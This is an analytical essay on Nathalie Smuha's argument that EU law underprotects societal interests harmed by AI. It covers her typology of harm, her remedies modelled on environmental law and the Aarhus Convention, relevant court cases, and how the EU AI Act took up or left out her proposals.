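# Nathalie Smuha's argument that AI regulation must address societal harm

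## Smuha's argument: three kinds of harm and the gap that individual rights leave

Nathalie Smuha is a legal scholar and philosopher who writes about how digital technology affects democracy, human rights and the rule of law. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) argued that artificial intelligence (AI) can harm the interests of society as a whole, beyond those of the people a system directly affects. She argued that European law protects these societal interests poorly because it relies so heavily on injured individuals going to court.

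Internet Policy Review published the article on 30 September 2021, when Smuha was a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium. According to the University of Toronto's profile *Nathalie A. Smuha*, she is now an assistant professor of law there and coordinated the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission had proposed the AI Act, a regulation on AI, in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states could still change the text when Smuha wrote.

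In the meantime, people in the EU harmed by an AI system had to rely mostly on older, more general law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations to have a legal ground, such as consent, before they process personal data. It also gives people the right to see their data, to demand its correction or erasure, and not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. Non-discrimination law covers people whom a system treats worse because of, for example, their skin colour. These rights depend largely on private enforcement, in which the people affected bring claims, whereas under public enforcement an authority can act without a claim from anyone injured. Private claimants also need standing, the right to bring a case before a court, which courts usually grant only to people with a personal stake in the matter.

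The GDPR also provides for public enforcement. It puts duties directly on organisations, which national data protection authorities supervise. Smuha acknowledges this, so her complaint is about the balance between public enforcement and enforcement by individuals.

### Three kinds of harm

Smuha takes her concept of harm from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined a harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg explained that a person has an interest in something when he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. A football fan who has placed no bet may badly want his team to win and still have no interest, in this sense, in the result. Smuha includes non-physical setbacks, such as the breach of a right, and notes that the law protects people against only some wrongful setbacks.

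Individual harm is a wrongful setback to an interest of an identifiable person. Smuha's example is a person of colour who suffers discrimination because a facial recognition system is biased.

Smuha uses "collective harm" to mean the sum of the similar harms that members of a group suffer, in this case all the people of colour whom the system wrongs. They may be strangers to each other.

Societal harm is a wrongful setback to an interest that society at large holds. Everyone, whatever their colour and whether or not a camera ever scans them, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. A white resident of a town without cameras cannot complain of discrimination, but on Smuha's view the system has still set back an interest that the resident shares with everyone else.

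Her second case is voter manipulation. AI systems can profile people from their personal data and target each of them with messages that exploit their weaknesses. Smuha cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used Facebook data for political targeting. How much such targeting changes votes is still disputed. A manipulated voter may have a claim under data protection law, but the damage to the election affects everyone, including people who never had a Facebook account.

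Consent makes this case harder. Smuha doubts that much online consent is real, because few people can follow the privacy notices or the long lists of third parties who may receive their data. Even if a user reads everything, understands it and agrees, that consent does not cover other people affected by the data. Smuha draws here on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, whose *Democratic Data* (2020) stresses that data are relational, meaning that a company can use what it learns from one person to target another who never handed over anything similar.

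The third case concerns public decisions, where governments use AI systems to help allocate welfare benefits, detect tax fraud and estimate whether an offender will reoffend. Somebody has to translate legal rules into software, and when a system learns from data, the translation depends on design choices that outsiders rarely see. An official still signs the decision and is responsible for its legality, but may lack the knowledge to judge the system's output. In an office with a long backlog, a careful check also looks like mere delay. A person who gets a wrong decision suffers individual harm and may invoke the right to good administration or to a fair trial. The societal interest at stake is the rule of law, which also matters to people who never go to court.

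Some invented numbers show how a societal harm differs from a sum of individual harms. Suppose an app overcharges each of a million users by €10. Nobody sues over €10, but a group claim can combine the losses into €10 million and pay its lawyers out of the proceeds. Now suppose candidate A leads candidate B by 25,000 votes in an electorate of a million, and a campaign uses profiling to deceive 20,000 of A's supporters into voting for B. Each switch cuts A's lead by two votes, so B wins by 15,000. A court could award each deceived voter €10, or €200,000 in all, but B would still be in office. The other 980,000 voters would receive nothing, though B governs them too. The damage also isn't proportional to the number of people deceived. If the campaign had deceived only 10,000, A would still have won by 5,000.

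### Why so few people sue

In each of the three cases, an individual suffers a wrong that a legal right covers. Smuha gives three reasons not to rely on lawsuits by those individuals to protect society as well.

One obstacle is what Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem. AI systems are opaque, and so is how companies and public bodies use them. People often never find out that a system has ranked them lower, flagged them or manipulated them. Those who suspect it must prove the harm and show that the system caused it, usually with evidence that the company or public body holds.

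A threshold problem also arises. Even someone who knows about the harm may find it trivial, or too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit, although the harm to society may be large.

The egocentrism problem arises when people accept the practice because they benefit from it. They agree to share their data in exchange for a service, and they do not know, or do not mind, that the data may contribute to harming others. By agreeing, they seem to waive their own protection, and they also make it harder for a third party to act on their behalf.

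The three problems are not equally strong objections to relying on individual rights. A defender of those rights could answer the knowledge gap with duties to disclose, and the threshold problem with group claims, which exist for that purpose. Both answers would repair the system of individual rights and leave it in place. The egocentrism problem is harder to answer, because a perfectly informed user with a free lawyer may still prefer the service to a lawsuit, while other people bear part of the harm. The label is perhaps unkind, since many users who click "agree" have no practical way of learning what follows. Bart van der Sloot and Sascha van Schendel, two privacy law scholars on whom Smuha relies, argued in *Procedural law for the data-driven society* (2021) that a legal regime that handles data harms one person at a time can leave the underlying causes untouched.

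Even if someone does sue, the societal part of the harm is difficult to put before a judge. It often appears only years after the system came into use, which makes it harder to trace to its cause. It is also hard to see, since the erosion of the rule of law can't be photographed like an oil spill and there is no agreed unit for measuring it.

Societal harm also tends to accumulate. One official who trusts a faulty risk score does little damage to the rule of law, but thousands doing so every day may damage it greatly, even though each can truthfully say that their own contribution was negligible. In 2026, the National Board of Trade Sweden argued in *Collective Societal Risks* that such cumulative effects of lawful AI systems still fall outside the EU's rules (the agency's "collective" risks are what Smuha would call societal).

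Accumulation leads to what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody is clearly responsible for it. Smuha finds it at three levels. Inside an AI system, components from different makers interact, and it may be unclear which component or interaction caused the harm. Inside the organisation that uses the system, different people handle different parts of the process. Across a network of organisations that use the same kind of application, the effects mix, making it nearly impossible to find the cause, if there is a single cause. In a welfare system, for instance, a software supplier, a caseworker and two hundred municipalities might all have contributed to the result.

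A public authority would face these obstacles too. An inspector would find it just as hard as a claimant to trace a decline in public trust to one piece of software, but would have the real advantage of not needing standing or bearing the personal cost of a lawsuit. Delay, intangibility and the number of actors involved are therefore better reasons to act before the harm occurs than to change who may sue afterwards. Smuha draws on both arguments when she turns to environmental law for remedies.

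Finally, societal harm is hard to express in the language of human rights, because a human right normally belongs to a person and a harm to society may not correspond to any particular right. Smuha follows the legal scholar Karen Yeung, whose 2019 study for the Council of Europe, *Responsibility and AI*, located the danger in damage to the social and moral foundations that allow democracies to protect rights. She argues that most human rights have a societal side, and she wants to supplement their private enforcement rather than discard the rights themselves.

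Much of this material predates 2021, and Smuha credits the earlier work. Her own contribution is mostly legal. She divides harm into three kinds, names three problems, and uses both to identify a gap in EU law.

### Does society have interests of its own?

Smuha makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a societal interest is irreducible, meaning that no sum of individual interests amounts to it. The second is that legal remedies that depend on individuals underprotect societal interests. She treats societal harm as a separate kind of harm and refers to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that society is an entity distinct from its members.

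Her examples support less than that. In the facial recognition case, she describes an interest that individuals of any colour share. It differs in content from the victim's interest in escaping discrimination, and many people who are not victims hold it, but they still hold it as individuals. It is close to what Feinberg calls a "pooled interest", in which separate people "share the risk of common failure or the fruits of an indivisible success". His examples are marriages and families, but an honest election looks like an indivisible success too.

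Feinberg also supplies a harder test. A passer-by who sees a hit-and-run driver knock down a stranger may be very upset, but the driver has left the passer-by's own interests largely intact. The white resident of the town without cameras may be in the same position. If she merely disapproves of discrimination, she is not harmed on Feinberg's analysis, because she also needs a stake of her own. The democracy case meets this test easily, because whoever wins the election governs everyone. The rule of law case meets it nearly as easily, because anyone may one day need a court. Equality takes more argument. The resident might have made a fair society one of her own lasting aims, which Feinberg would accept as an interest, but that interest would belong to her and others like her, and perhaps not to everybody.

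Interests that belong to society and to no one in particular also call for caution because "harm to society" can easily come to mean "change that the majority dislikes". An argument by the English judge Patrick Devlin, which Feinberg discussed in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, shows this. Devlin held that a shared morality binds a community together and that the criminal law may therefore suppress private immorality to prevent harm to society itself. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart answered that a society may need some shared morality without needing the one it happens to have.

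As a partial safeguard, Smuha points to Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union for a list of societal interests. It names human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and respect for human rights as the Union's values, though she concedes that member states interpret them differently. Feinberg remarked about Devlin that political institutions have known and lawful procedures for change, so it is possible to say when someone subverts them, while a moral code has no such procedures. By that standard, interference with an election is a fairly clear setback. Polarisation, which Smuha also lists among the possible effects of manipulation, is much less clear, because citizens may lawfully come to disagree more.

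Smuha's legal claim holds even if the societal interest in an honest election is reducible to a million individual stakes in one indivisible thing. In the invented election, each voter's stake is the same as everyone else's, so nobody can show the special personal injury that standing usually requires. Nobody gains enough from suing to justify the cost, and everybody would benefit if somebody else sued. The underprotection follows from the rules on standing and from who pays, so a reader who finds Durkheim's view extravagant can reject it and still accept the gap Smuha identifies.

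The dispute affects the choice of remedy. If societal interests are individuals' stakes in a shared good, looser standing rules and better group actions might close much of the gap. But if they are something more, no group of individuals, however large, is quite the right claimant.

### Cases that individual rights have won

Courts have already used individual rights to stop practices that affect a whole society. The two examples that best support Smuha's critics, both Dutch, come from her own article.

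SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) was a legal instrument that the Dutch government used to link and analyse data from several authorities to find likely fraud. In February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) held that the legislation behind it violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The legislation was too opaque for anyone to verify how SyRI worked, and the court declared that it had no binding effect. An individual right was therefore enough to bring down a system that could reach a large part of the population.

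Who was allowed to sue matters as much as who won. The court turned away two private citizens, authors and columnists with serious worries about SyRI. Because of the knowledge gap problem, they could not point to any fact suggesting that SyRI had processed their own data, and the possibility that it might process the data of anyone in the listed categories was not enough. The court admitted three civil society organisations without requiring a named victim, because the Dutch Civil Code lets groups sue for the interests they exist to promote and the court accepted that these three promoted the general interest.

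The case therefore confirms what Smuha says about individuals who sue alone, but it also shows that a legal system can let organisations sue in the general interest while leaving the underlying right an individual one. From Smuha's point of view, the reasoning was still somewhat one-sided. Article 8 required the court to balance private life against a social interest, and the social interest it weighed was the State's interest in fighting fraud. The Hague District Court did observe that citizens lose trust in a government that protects privacy poorly, but it did not treat damage to the rule of law as a separate ground.

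In a case brought by the Urgenda foundation, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld an order that the Dutch State cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent by the end of 2020, compared with 1990. The court rejected the State's argument that the rights to life and to private and family life protect individuals and not society as a whole, so that a foundation could not bundle them into one claim. It also addressed several of the features that Smuha considers awkward. It held that the State must act against hazards that threaten the whole population, even if they materialise only over the long term. It also refused to excuse the Netherlands on the ground that other countries emit far more, which directly answers the problem of many hands.

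Smuha replies that courts in such cases typically still require proof of individual harm, so this route will not be open everywhere or for every interest. Urgenda supports her point that some interests may be excluded. The foundation sued on behalf of the current inhabitants of the Netherlands, whose lives and homes are endangered by a warmer climate. In Smuha's terms, that comes close to a very large collective harm. The judges could also rely on a broad scientific consensus and an internationally endorsed range for emissions cuts, 25 to 40 per cent. Nobody can give a court a comparable figure for how much automated decision-making would undermine the rule of law.

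Smuha's reply on the GDPR needs some correction. Article 80 allows a person to mandate a non-profit organisation to act on their behalf, and it permits member states to let such organisations act without a mandate. Smuha pointed out in a note that an organisation acting without a mandate must still show that someone's data rights were infringed, so individual harm remains a requirement and a person's consent or ignorance can still defeat the claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice read the provision similarly when a consumer association sued Meta over free games on Facebook. The association, which named no victim and had no mandate from one, said the games did not properly inform users about what they were consenting to.

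The German judges referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022), which ruled that national law may let a consumer association sue without a mandate and, as SCL's *Consumer protection associations may bring legal proceedings* reported, whether or not a particular person's rights have been infringed. That removes much of the obstacle Smuha described a year earlier. But Article 80 only gives member states an option, as the court confirmed, and an association that relies on it must still allege a breach of data protection law. If a campaign sways an election with data that voters knowingly and validly agreed to share for that purpose, the association has no such breach to allege.

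## The remedies she takes from environmental law

Smuha looks for remedies in EU environmental law because it already protects an interest that doesn't belong to any single claimant. She imagines a resident of city A who does not know or care about local pollution. The pollution may still harm people in city B, in another country or in a later generation, and they would have no protection if the law relied on that resident to sue.

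The harm from pollution, like the AI harms Smuha describes, is often delayed and cumulative, and each person's loss may be too small to sue over or too hard to prove. EU lawmakers accepted early on that a clean environment matters to society as a whole, and they gradually added mechanisms that work without proof of individual harm. Most of these aim to prevent damage, because compensation does not undo it.

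In a note, Smuha mentions a complaint that environmental law focuses too much on society and should also give each person a right to a healthy environment. That complaint tends to support her view that protections for society and for individuals belong together.

### Oversight, monitoring and procedural rights

Smuha models public oversight on the environmental impact assessment, which EU directives require for plans and projects likely to affect the environment significantly. Before an authority approves a motorway, for instance, someone must study its environmental effects, and the public may comment. According to Smuha, people may comment even if they do not expect the project to harm them.

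Under Smuha's proposal, developers and deployers of AI would assess in advance how a system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, justify their design choices in light of those effects, and publish the assessment. Where a project could considerably affect societal interests, they would also have to let the public take part. Smuha also wants binding standards specific to the interest at stake, because a rule that merely repeats the duty to respect human rights adds little. Organisations could show compliance through audits or certification, and public authorities would enforce the standards at national or EU level.

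Smuha's model for public monitoring is the European Environment Agency, which works with national agencies to give policymakers and the public independent information on the environment. She proposes that a new or existing agency do the same for AI's effects on societal interests. This would narrow the knowledge gap, since most citizens and many public bodies lack the expertise to do the analysis themselves. It would also catch effects that separate assessments miss. For example, two hundred municipalities might each assess their own welfare system and find a small effect, without anyone assessing the combined effect of all two hundred.

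The procedural rights come from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty with three pillars:

- **Information.** Anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and authorities must publish some of it unasked.
- **Participation.** The public may comment on decisions that affect the environment. The authority must take the comments into account and give reasons for what it decides.
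- **Access to justice.** Members of the public may challenge decisions that breach these two rights or environmental law in general.

Smuha would give people similar rights over the AI systems that public authorities use, including systems bought from private suppliers. Ideally, researchers, journalists and civil society organisations could audit a system themselves, subject to privacy law and exceptions such as national security. People could comment before an authority buys, builds or deploys a system that may affect a societal interest. Any member of society could challenge a public decision in court if it was made without a comprehensive assessment, without public participation or in breach of the rules on AI. The claimant would not have to show individual or collective harm.

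This right to sue would go further than the Aarhus Convention does. Smuha describes the Aarhus right as belonging to all members of society, but the Convention lets each state set criteria for who may use it. Hadjiyianni (2026) explains in *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* that, according to the Convention's compliance committee, states need not let everyone challenge every decision, but may not set criteria so strict that they shut out all or almost all environmental organisations. A legislator who copied the Convention faithfully could therefore give standing to organisations, much as Dutch law did in the SyRI case, and still turn away ordinary citizens.

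### From procurement to audit

To show how the mechanisms would fit together, Smuha gives the example of a public administration that is considering an AI system for its decisions. Before designing or buying the system, the administration assesses its likely impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It publishes the assessment, and anyone with an interest in the matter can point out what the assessment missed.

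If the project goes ahead, the system must meet standards on documentation, logging, unjust bias, accuracy and robustness. After deployment, the administration evaluates it regularly and keeps it open to independent audit. The public receives the information needed to carry out an audit or, at least, the auditor's results.

Under this scheme, the two private citizens whom the Dutch court turned away in the SyRI case could have read and commented on an assessment, or sued if the government had skipped it. They would not have had to show that SyRI had processed their data. The judges would also have had an easier question to answer, because whether an administration made a comprehensive assessment is much less open to argument than how far a fraud-detection system has weakened the rule of law.

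Smuha does not say what finding in an assessment should make the administration drop the system. The administration could publish an unfavourable assessment, receive public comments and still buy the system. The standards on bias and accuracy would still apply, but they concern how well a system works, not whether the administration should use it at all. Elsewhere in the article, Smuha asks whether an independent authority should have to authorise some systems in advance, especially in the public sector. That would help, provided the authority had grounds for refusing.

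### Private companies and an undefined term

Smuha is more tentative about extending the rights to private settings. She wants policymakers to explore this where the use of AI significantly affects a societal interest. Her example is social media platforms, which have become part of the public sphere and so shape how a society debates. She accepts that the law must respect trade secrets and intellectual property.

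If an effect on a "societal interest" triggers the duties, companies need to know what a societal interest is, but EU law does not define the term. This is a serious difficulty for these remedies, though Smuha discusses it only in a note. She points to the values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, but acknowledges that these values do not by themselves give the Union power to legislate. She also notes that the Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, referred to "societal harm" and "societal risks" without defining them precisely.

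Article 2 is a broad list for deciding which systems the duties cover. A platform that ranks political news plainly affects democracy. A dating app or a supermarket's pricing software might affect equality, but its owner could hardly tell from the treaty whether the duties applied. A workable law would probably have to name the kinds of system or company it covers.

### Measuring damage to the rule of law

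Smuha concedes that the analogy with environmental law has limits, mainly because damage to the rule of law is much less tangible than an oil spill and therefore harder to measure. She proposes breaking the abstract interest into more concrete elements. She cites the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index and the European Commission's first Rule of Law Report, both from 2020, which assess countries by their systems and policies.

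This answer works better for monitoring than for compliance. An agency could not tell from a country's falling score whether software, a budget cut or a new justice minister was to blame, but the fall could still prompt it to investigate. Smuha warns that many societal risks are not specific to AI, and that broader remedies may sometimes work better. A supplier has to know whether its own product passes, which it cannot learn from a national index. Smuha acknowledges that compliance standards need verifiable criteria.

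*The European Union's AI Act* (2025), a book chapter that Smuha wrote with Karen Yeung, gives a much more sceptical account of such standards. The authors' note credits that part of the chapter mainly to Yeung, so it isn't simply a case of Smuha changing her mind. The argument is that people can observe and measure the risks from chemicals, machinery or industrial waste, whereas fundamental rights are political constructs. To decide whether someone has interfered with a right, a court examines the scope of the right and the particular circumstances, and may then ask whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. The rules of the European standards bodies, however, call for "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods". A standard could require, say, that a fraud-detection system wrongly flag no more than 2 per cent of the people it checks, but it could not settle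 whether the office was justified in checking them because of where they live.

The chapter also reports a practical problem with impact assessments. When the Commission's expert group piloted an assessment list for AI, most respondents did not understand why they had to consider fundamental rights at all.

Audits can fail too. Smuha partly relied on them in 2021, though she cautioned that audits of algorithms have limits. About 40,000 women in France received breast implants that the manufacturer, PIP, had filled with industrial-grade silicone. A reputable German body had certified the implants without having to inspect them, because its job was to audit PIP's quality management system. The scandal suggests that an auditor of an AI system needs access to the system and the decisions it influences, as well as its paperwork.

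Yeung doubts that rights can be measured, while Smuha's indicators concern interests such as the rule of law, so the two positions do not flatly contradict each other. But if one person's right is hard to measure, an interest shared by a whole society is unlikely to be easier. The objection matters most for oversight that depends on numerical thresholds, and less for published assessments, which can be argued and answered in words.

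### How the EU kept its own Aarhus promises

Smuha acknowledged that she did not analyse how the environmental mechanisms fall short, but she mentioned one important failure in a note. In March 2017, the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee found that the EU was in breach of the rules on access to justice. The committee held that neither the EU's Aarhus Regulation nor the case law of its Court of Justice met the Convention's requirements (Council of the European Union, 2017).

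The main obstacle in the case law is a test from 1963. People who want to challenge an EU measure that is not addressed to them can generally show the necessary "individual concern" if they belong to a closed group that was identifiable when the EU adopted the measure. Hadjiyianni finds that citizens and environmental organisations almost never pass this test, because environmental harm is diffuse. Almost nobody can therefore directly challenge a measure that does a little harm to everyone. Smuha found the same gap in the law on AI, and it remained in environmental law, the field she took as her model.

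The Aarhus Regulation also let environmental organisations ask an EU institution to review its own decision. Between June 2007 and December 2020, the Commission rejected about 80 per cent of these requests as wholly or partly inadmissible. More than half of those failed because the measure was general and did not concern a particular person or company. No request led the Commission to revise or withdraw a measure.

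The EU amended the Regulation in 2021 so that organisations can also challenge general measures, including those that have another aim but breach environmental law. Since April 2023, other members of the public have also been able to request a review, through a lawyer or an environmental organisation. They must either show that the measure impairs their rights and affects them more directly than the public at large, or show a sufficient public interest and gather 4,000 supporters from at least five member states, with at least 250 from each. The second option comes close to what Smuha wants because it requires no individual harm, but nobody had used it by October 2025.

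Organisations have made many more requests for review since the reform widened the rules. The Commission registered 69 between December 2021 and July 2025, compared with 48 in all the years before the reform. It now rejects a larger share of requests on their substance and fewer on admissibility. But the institution that adopted a measure still reviews it. An organisation that then goes to court can challenge only the institution's reply, and the judges look for a manifest error. Hadjiyianni expects the practical impact to remain limited.

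The compliance committee found a further breach in March 2021, in a case about a British nuclear power station. Environmental organisations could not challenge the Commission's approval of state aid (government support for businesses), even when the aid breached environmental law. In May 2025 the Commission created a review procedure, but it covers only 12 to 18 decisions a year. The Convention's member parties found the EU in compliance on 20 November 2025, according to the European Commission's *State aid* (2025), a presentation to national officials.

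The record is therefore both encouraging and cautionary for Smuha. An outside committee with no power to impose its findings twice pushed the EU into changing its rules, but this took years, and the EU used its political weight to delay formal endorsement of both findings. At the November 2025 meeting, the EU and its member states also proposed postponing decisions on recent findings and secured talks on the compliance procedure. In its note *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025), the Council explained this by citing a lack of time to study complex findings. The legal scholars Barritt and Leino-Sandberg think such moves undermine the compliance system. An AI version that existed only in EU legislation would have no such outside committee.

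### Associations before the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, has been more generous to associations. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), it allowed an association of older Swiss women to sue over climate policy but held that four individual women did not qualify as victims. The judges relied heavily on the Aarhus Convention, which appears 52 times in the judgment, according to ClientEarth's *Victim or not*.

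The court followed the same pattern in an October 2025 case against Norway, giving standing to Greenpeace Nordic but refusing victim status to the individuals (Kınık, 2025, *The ECtHR's Take on Victim Status and its Recent Climate Change Cases*). Peters (2026), in *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims*, reports that a growing number of climate cases are inadmissible, largely because the court reads the victim requirement so strictly.

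It is uncertain whether associations could use this opening against harmful AI. In January 2025 the court found that Italy had failed to protect the lives of residents from decades of illegal waste dumping in the Campania region (Sefkow-Werner, 2025, *Individual vs. representative applications or environment vs. climate issues*). But it refused to hear the associations. Opinio Juris' *Not a Leg to Stand On* (2025) attributes the difference from climate cases to the court's view that climate change is diffuse, while pollution has specific victims in specific places.

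A biased welfare system looks more like the Campania dumps, because it wrongs particular people, even if they never find out, while election manipulation reaches everyone and so looks more like climate change. But the Swiss association had standing because it represented individuals whose own rights were at stake, and the court still excludes claims brought purely in the public interest. An association that sued over a manipulated election on the same basis would be suing over what Smuha calls a collective harm, and would still have no claim for the societal harm.

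## What the EU AI Act took up and what it left out

Smuha ended her 2021 article by testing the Commission's proposed AI Act, then five months old, against her three remedies. The proposal sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, set requirements that "high-risk" systems had to meet before being sold or used, imposed transparency duties on some others, and left the rest to voluntary codes. It placed most duties on providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and fewer on deployers, which use it.

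### Her verdict on the proposal

Smuha praised the plan for public enforcement, under which national authorities would check that high-risk systems met the rules and could impose heavy fines. She took this as a sign that the Commission saw AI's risks as a matter for society at large. She also welcomed a public database of high-risk systems.

But she thought the Commission had perhaps moved too far from private to public enforcement, because its proposal relied entirely on the authorities. Neither citizens nor civil society organisations could lodge a complaint. Providers had to assess risks but did not have to publish the results, and outsiders could not comment on them. No agency would study the long-term effects of AI on equality or the rule of law. The proposal also imposed obligations but created no new rights, so anyone who wanted to challenge a system in court would still have to prove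 individual harm.

Smuha then listed four signs that the drafters had thought almost exclusively about individuals:

- The ban on manipulative AI applied only to "physical or psychological harm" to a person. A campaign that swung an election without making anyone ill would have escaped it.
- The proposal judged each high-risk system in isolation and ignored the cumulative or long-term effects of widespread use.
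- The Commission could add a system to the high-risk list only if it threatened health, safety or fundamental rights. A threat to democracy or the rule of law was not enough.
- Most emotion recognition, and most software that sorts people into categories by their biometric data, did not count as high-risk.

The last of these is the weakest evidence for her thesis. A person whose employer scans her face for signs of boredom has a valid individual complaint, so a lawmaker who cared only about individuals could have banned the practice. The other three are gaps that better protection of individuals would not necessarily close.

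### Who asked for "societal harm"

In June 2019, before Smuha's article appeared, the Commission's expert group on AI recommended taking account of "both individual and societal risks". Smuha was still the group's coordinator and Karen Yeung was a member, but the published record does not show who wrote the phrase. According to Smuha and Yeung's 2025 chapter, the Commission largely overlooked the group's advice on democracy and the rule of law when it published its legislative plans in 2020.

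Several respondents to the Commission's consultation on the 2021 proposal complained about the same gap. On 5 August 2021, Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues objected in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* that the manipulation ban left out financial, cultural, collective and societal harms. They suggested that the ban also cover harm to groups and to the values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union. They also wanted the public to have a say in changes to the high-risk list, and people subject to a system to have a say in how much remaining risk was acceptable. Their proposed right to complain was fairly modest, since it covered only individuals with suspicions about a system they were themselves subject to.

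In its submission on the same day, the European consumer organisation BEUC pointed out that the ban did not cover economic or societal harm. A few days later, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), researchers from Cambridge and Valencia, gave examples in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* of harm that might not directly affect any individual. AI-generated fakes could lower trust in scientific information, and digital assistants could favour some ideologies over others. The researchers wanted the Commission to be able to classify a system as high-risk if it posed a substantial risk of societal harm, and they wanted providers to evaluate such harm. They also asked for complaint channels for NGOs, trade unions, competitors and whistle-blowers.

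Smuha's article came out at the end of September 2021. In January 2022, the Future of Life Institute's campaign paper *Manipulation and the AI Act* cited her when it asked lawmakers to add societal harm to Article 5, the list of banned practices. The institute used her point that a system may do only modest harm to individuals and still hurt society. To keep the ban narrow, it suggested protecting only democracy, the rule of law and equality, or using a definition from the Digital Services Act.

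Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) did add the word "societal", but to a recital. The Commission had written that harm from AI might be "material or immaterial". The European Parliament (2024) added "including physical, psychological, societal or economic harm" in amendments adopted in June 2023, and the phrase remains in Recital 5 of the final Act. None of these documents shows that MEPs took the word from Smuha, and they could have found it in any of the submissions or in the expert group's advice. The one request that demonstrably drew on her article, the change to Article 5, failed.

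### Recitals and articles

An EU regulation opens with numbered recitals, which explain why lawmakers adopted it. The articles that follow create the duties, rights and powers. Courts may use a recital to interpret an unclear article. But under the settled case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a recital has no binding force of its own and cannot override an article, so no authority can fine a company for breaching Recital 5.

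Recital 5's reference to societal harm changes little about the ban on manipulation. Article 5 now covers manipulation that causes "significant harm" but does not define the term, so a court might look to Recital 5 and accept that significant harm can be societal. But the same article requires the harm to fall on a person or a group of persons. Recital 29, which deals specifically with manipulation, also mentions effects on health and on financial interests. A court could perhaps interpret the kind of harm broadly, but it would still have to identify a person or group who was harmed.

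Article 1 is more promising, because it is an operative article and names democracy and the rule of law among the things the Act protects. The European Parliament's version of the opening recital had listed democracy and the rule of law alongside fundamental rights, but the final Act refers to fundamental rights "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection".

On a generous reading, every later article about risks to fundamental rights therefore covers risks to democracy too. The Commission could then add a system to the high-risk list because it endangers elections, even if nobody can identify the people it wrongs. On a stricter reading, democracy is not a right that anyone holds, and the later articles mostly concern which people a system affects. The stricter reading fits the detailed provisions better, but a court could reasonably adopt the generous one, which gives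 more effect to Article 1.

### What changed between 2021 and 2024

The table compares what Smuha asked for or criticised with the proposal and with the Act as adopted in June 2024.

| Smuha's concern | Proposal of April 2021 | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of societal interests | Recitals stress health, safety and fundamental rights | Article 1 names democracy and the rule of law, as part of fundamental rights |
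| Manipulation that harms society | Bans it only for physical or psychological harm to a person | Article 5 bans it for significant harm to a person or group |
| Societal risk as a ground for high-risk status | No | No (Article 7) |
| Cumulative and long-term effects | No duty to consider them | No general duty for high-risk systems |
| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Mostly transparency duties | Article 5 bans some uses; Annex III makes others high-risk |
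| Gaps in the high-risk list | No entry for election influence | Annex III includes systems for influencing elections or votes |
| Published impact assessments, open to comment | Providers assess risks but publish nothing | Article 27 makes some deployers assess effects on fundamental rights; public authorities publish a summary; no right to comment |
| Complaints to the authority | No right | Article 85 gives the right to anyone |
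| Access to court without individual harm | No | No; Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation |
| Independent monitoring of effects on society | No | No; an advisory forum of stakeholders advises the Commission |
| Public information | Public database of high-risk systems | Keeps the database and adds use by public authorities; hides police and migration entries |

Lawmakers moved furthest on biometrics. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools (except for medical and safety uses) and software that infers traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data. Of Smuha's four signs, this was the only one that could be explained just as well in terms of individual rights.

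Lawmakers also broadened the manipulation ban. It no longer requires subliminal techniques or physical or psychological harm, and it covers harm to groups. In Smuha's terms, they extended it from individual to collective harm, but not to societal harm.

Article 7 still lets the Commission add a system to the high-risk list only if it falls within one of eight listed areas and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. In deciding, the Commission must consider the system's benefits for individuals, groups or "society at large". The corresponding criterion for harm refers to multiple persons and particular groups, so it covers harm to society much less clearly.

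### Elections on the high-risk list

The best evidence that the Act addresses more than harm to individuals is the entry on elections in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. It covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or the way people vote. An election outcome is a societal interest, and the entry applies even if a provider can show that no voter was harmed.

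High-risk status gives limited protection because it does not forbid a system. The provider must manage risks, check its data, keep records, allow human oversight and ensure accuracy. As the 2025 chapter points out, most of these requirements concern whether software works as intended, so a system that reliably changes votes and keeps good records could satisfy many of them. The entry also excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as campaign logistics software, so a program that plans which doors volunteers knock on is probably exempt.

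Most campaigns would not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment either. Article 27 imposes that duty on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A political party or a consultancy like Cambridge Analytica would not normally fall into any of these groups, even if it used AI to sway a national election.

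### Assessments and complaints

Where Article 27 applies, the deployer must describe how it will use the system, which categories of people the use may affect, what harm they may suffer and what it will do if that harm occurs. It must then report the results to the authority. This assessment covers individual harm and, if the deployer is thorough, collective harm. It does not require the deployer to consider how the system affects the rule of law, or the combined effects of its own use and that of others.

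A public authority must also enter a summary of its assessment's findings in the EU database, which partly addresses Smuha's complaint about secrecy. Banks and insurers have no such duty, and police and migration authorities register in a section closed to the public. Nobody has a right to comment before deployment. In the 2025 chapter, Smuha also worried about the Act's planned automated tool that would let deployers complete the assessment "in a simplified manner", which she expected to encourage box-ticking.

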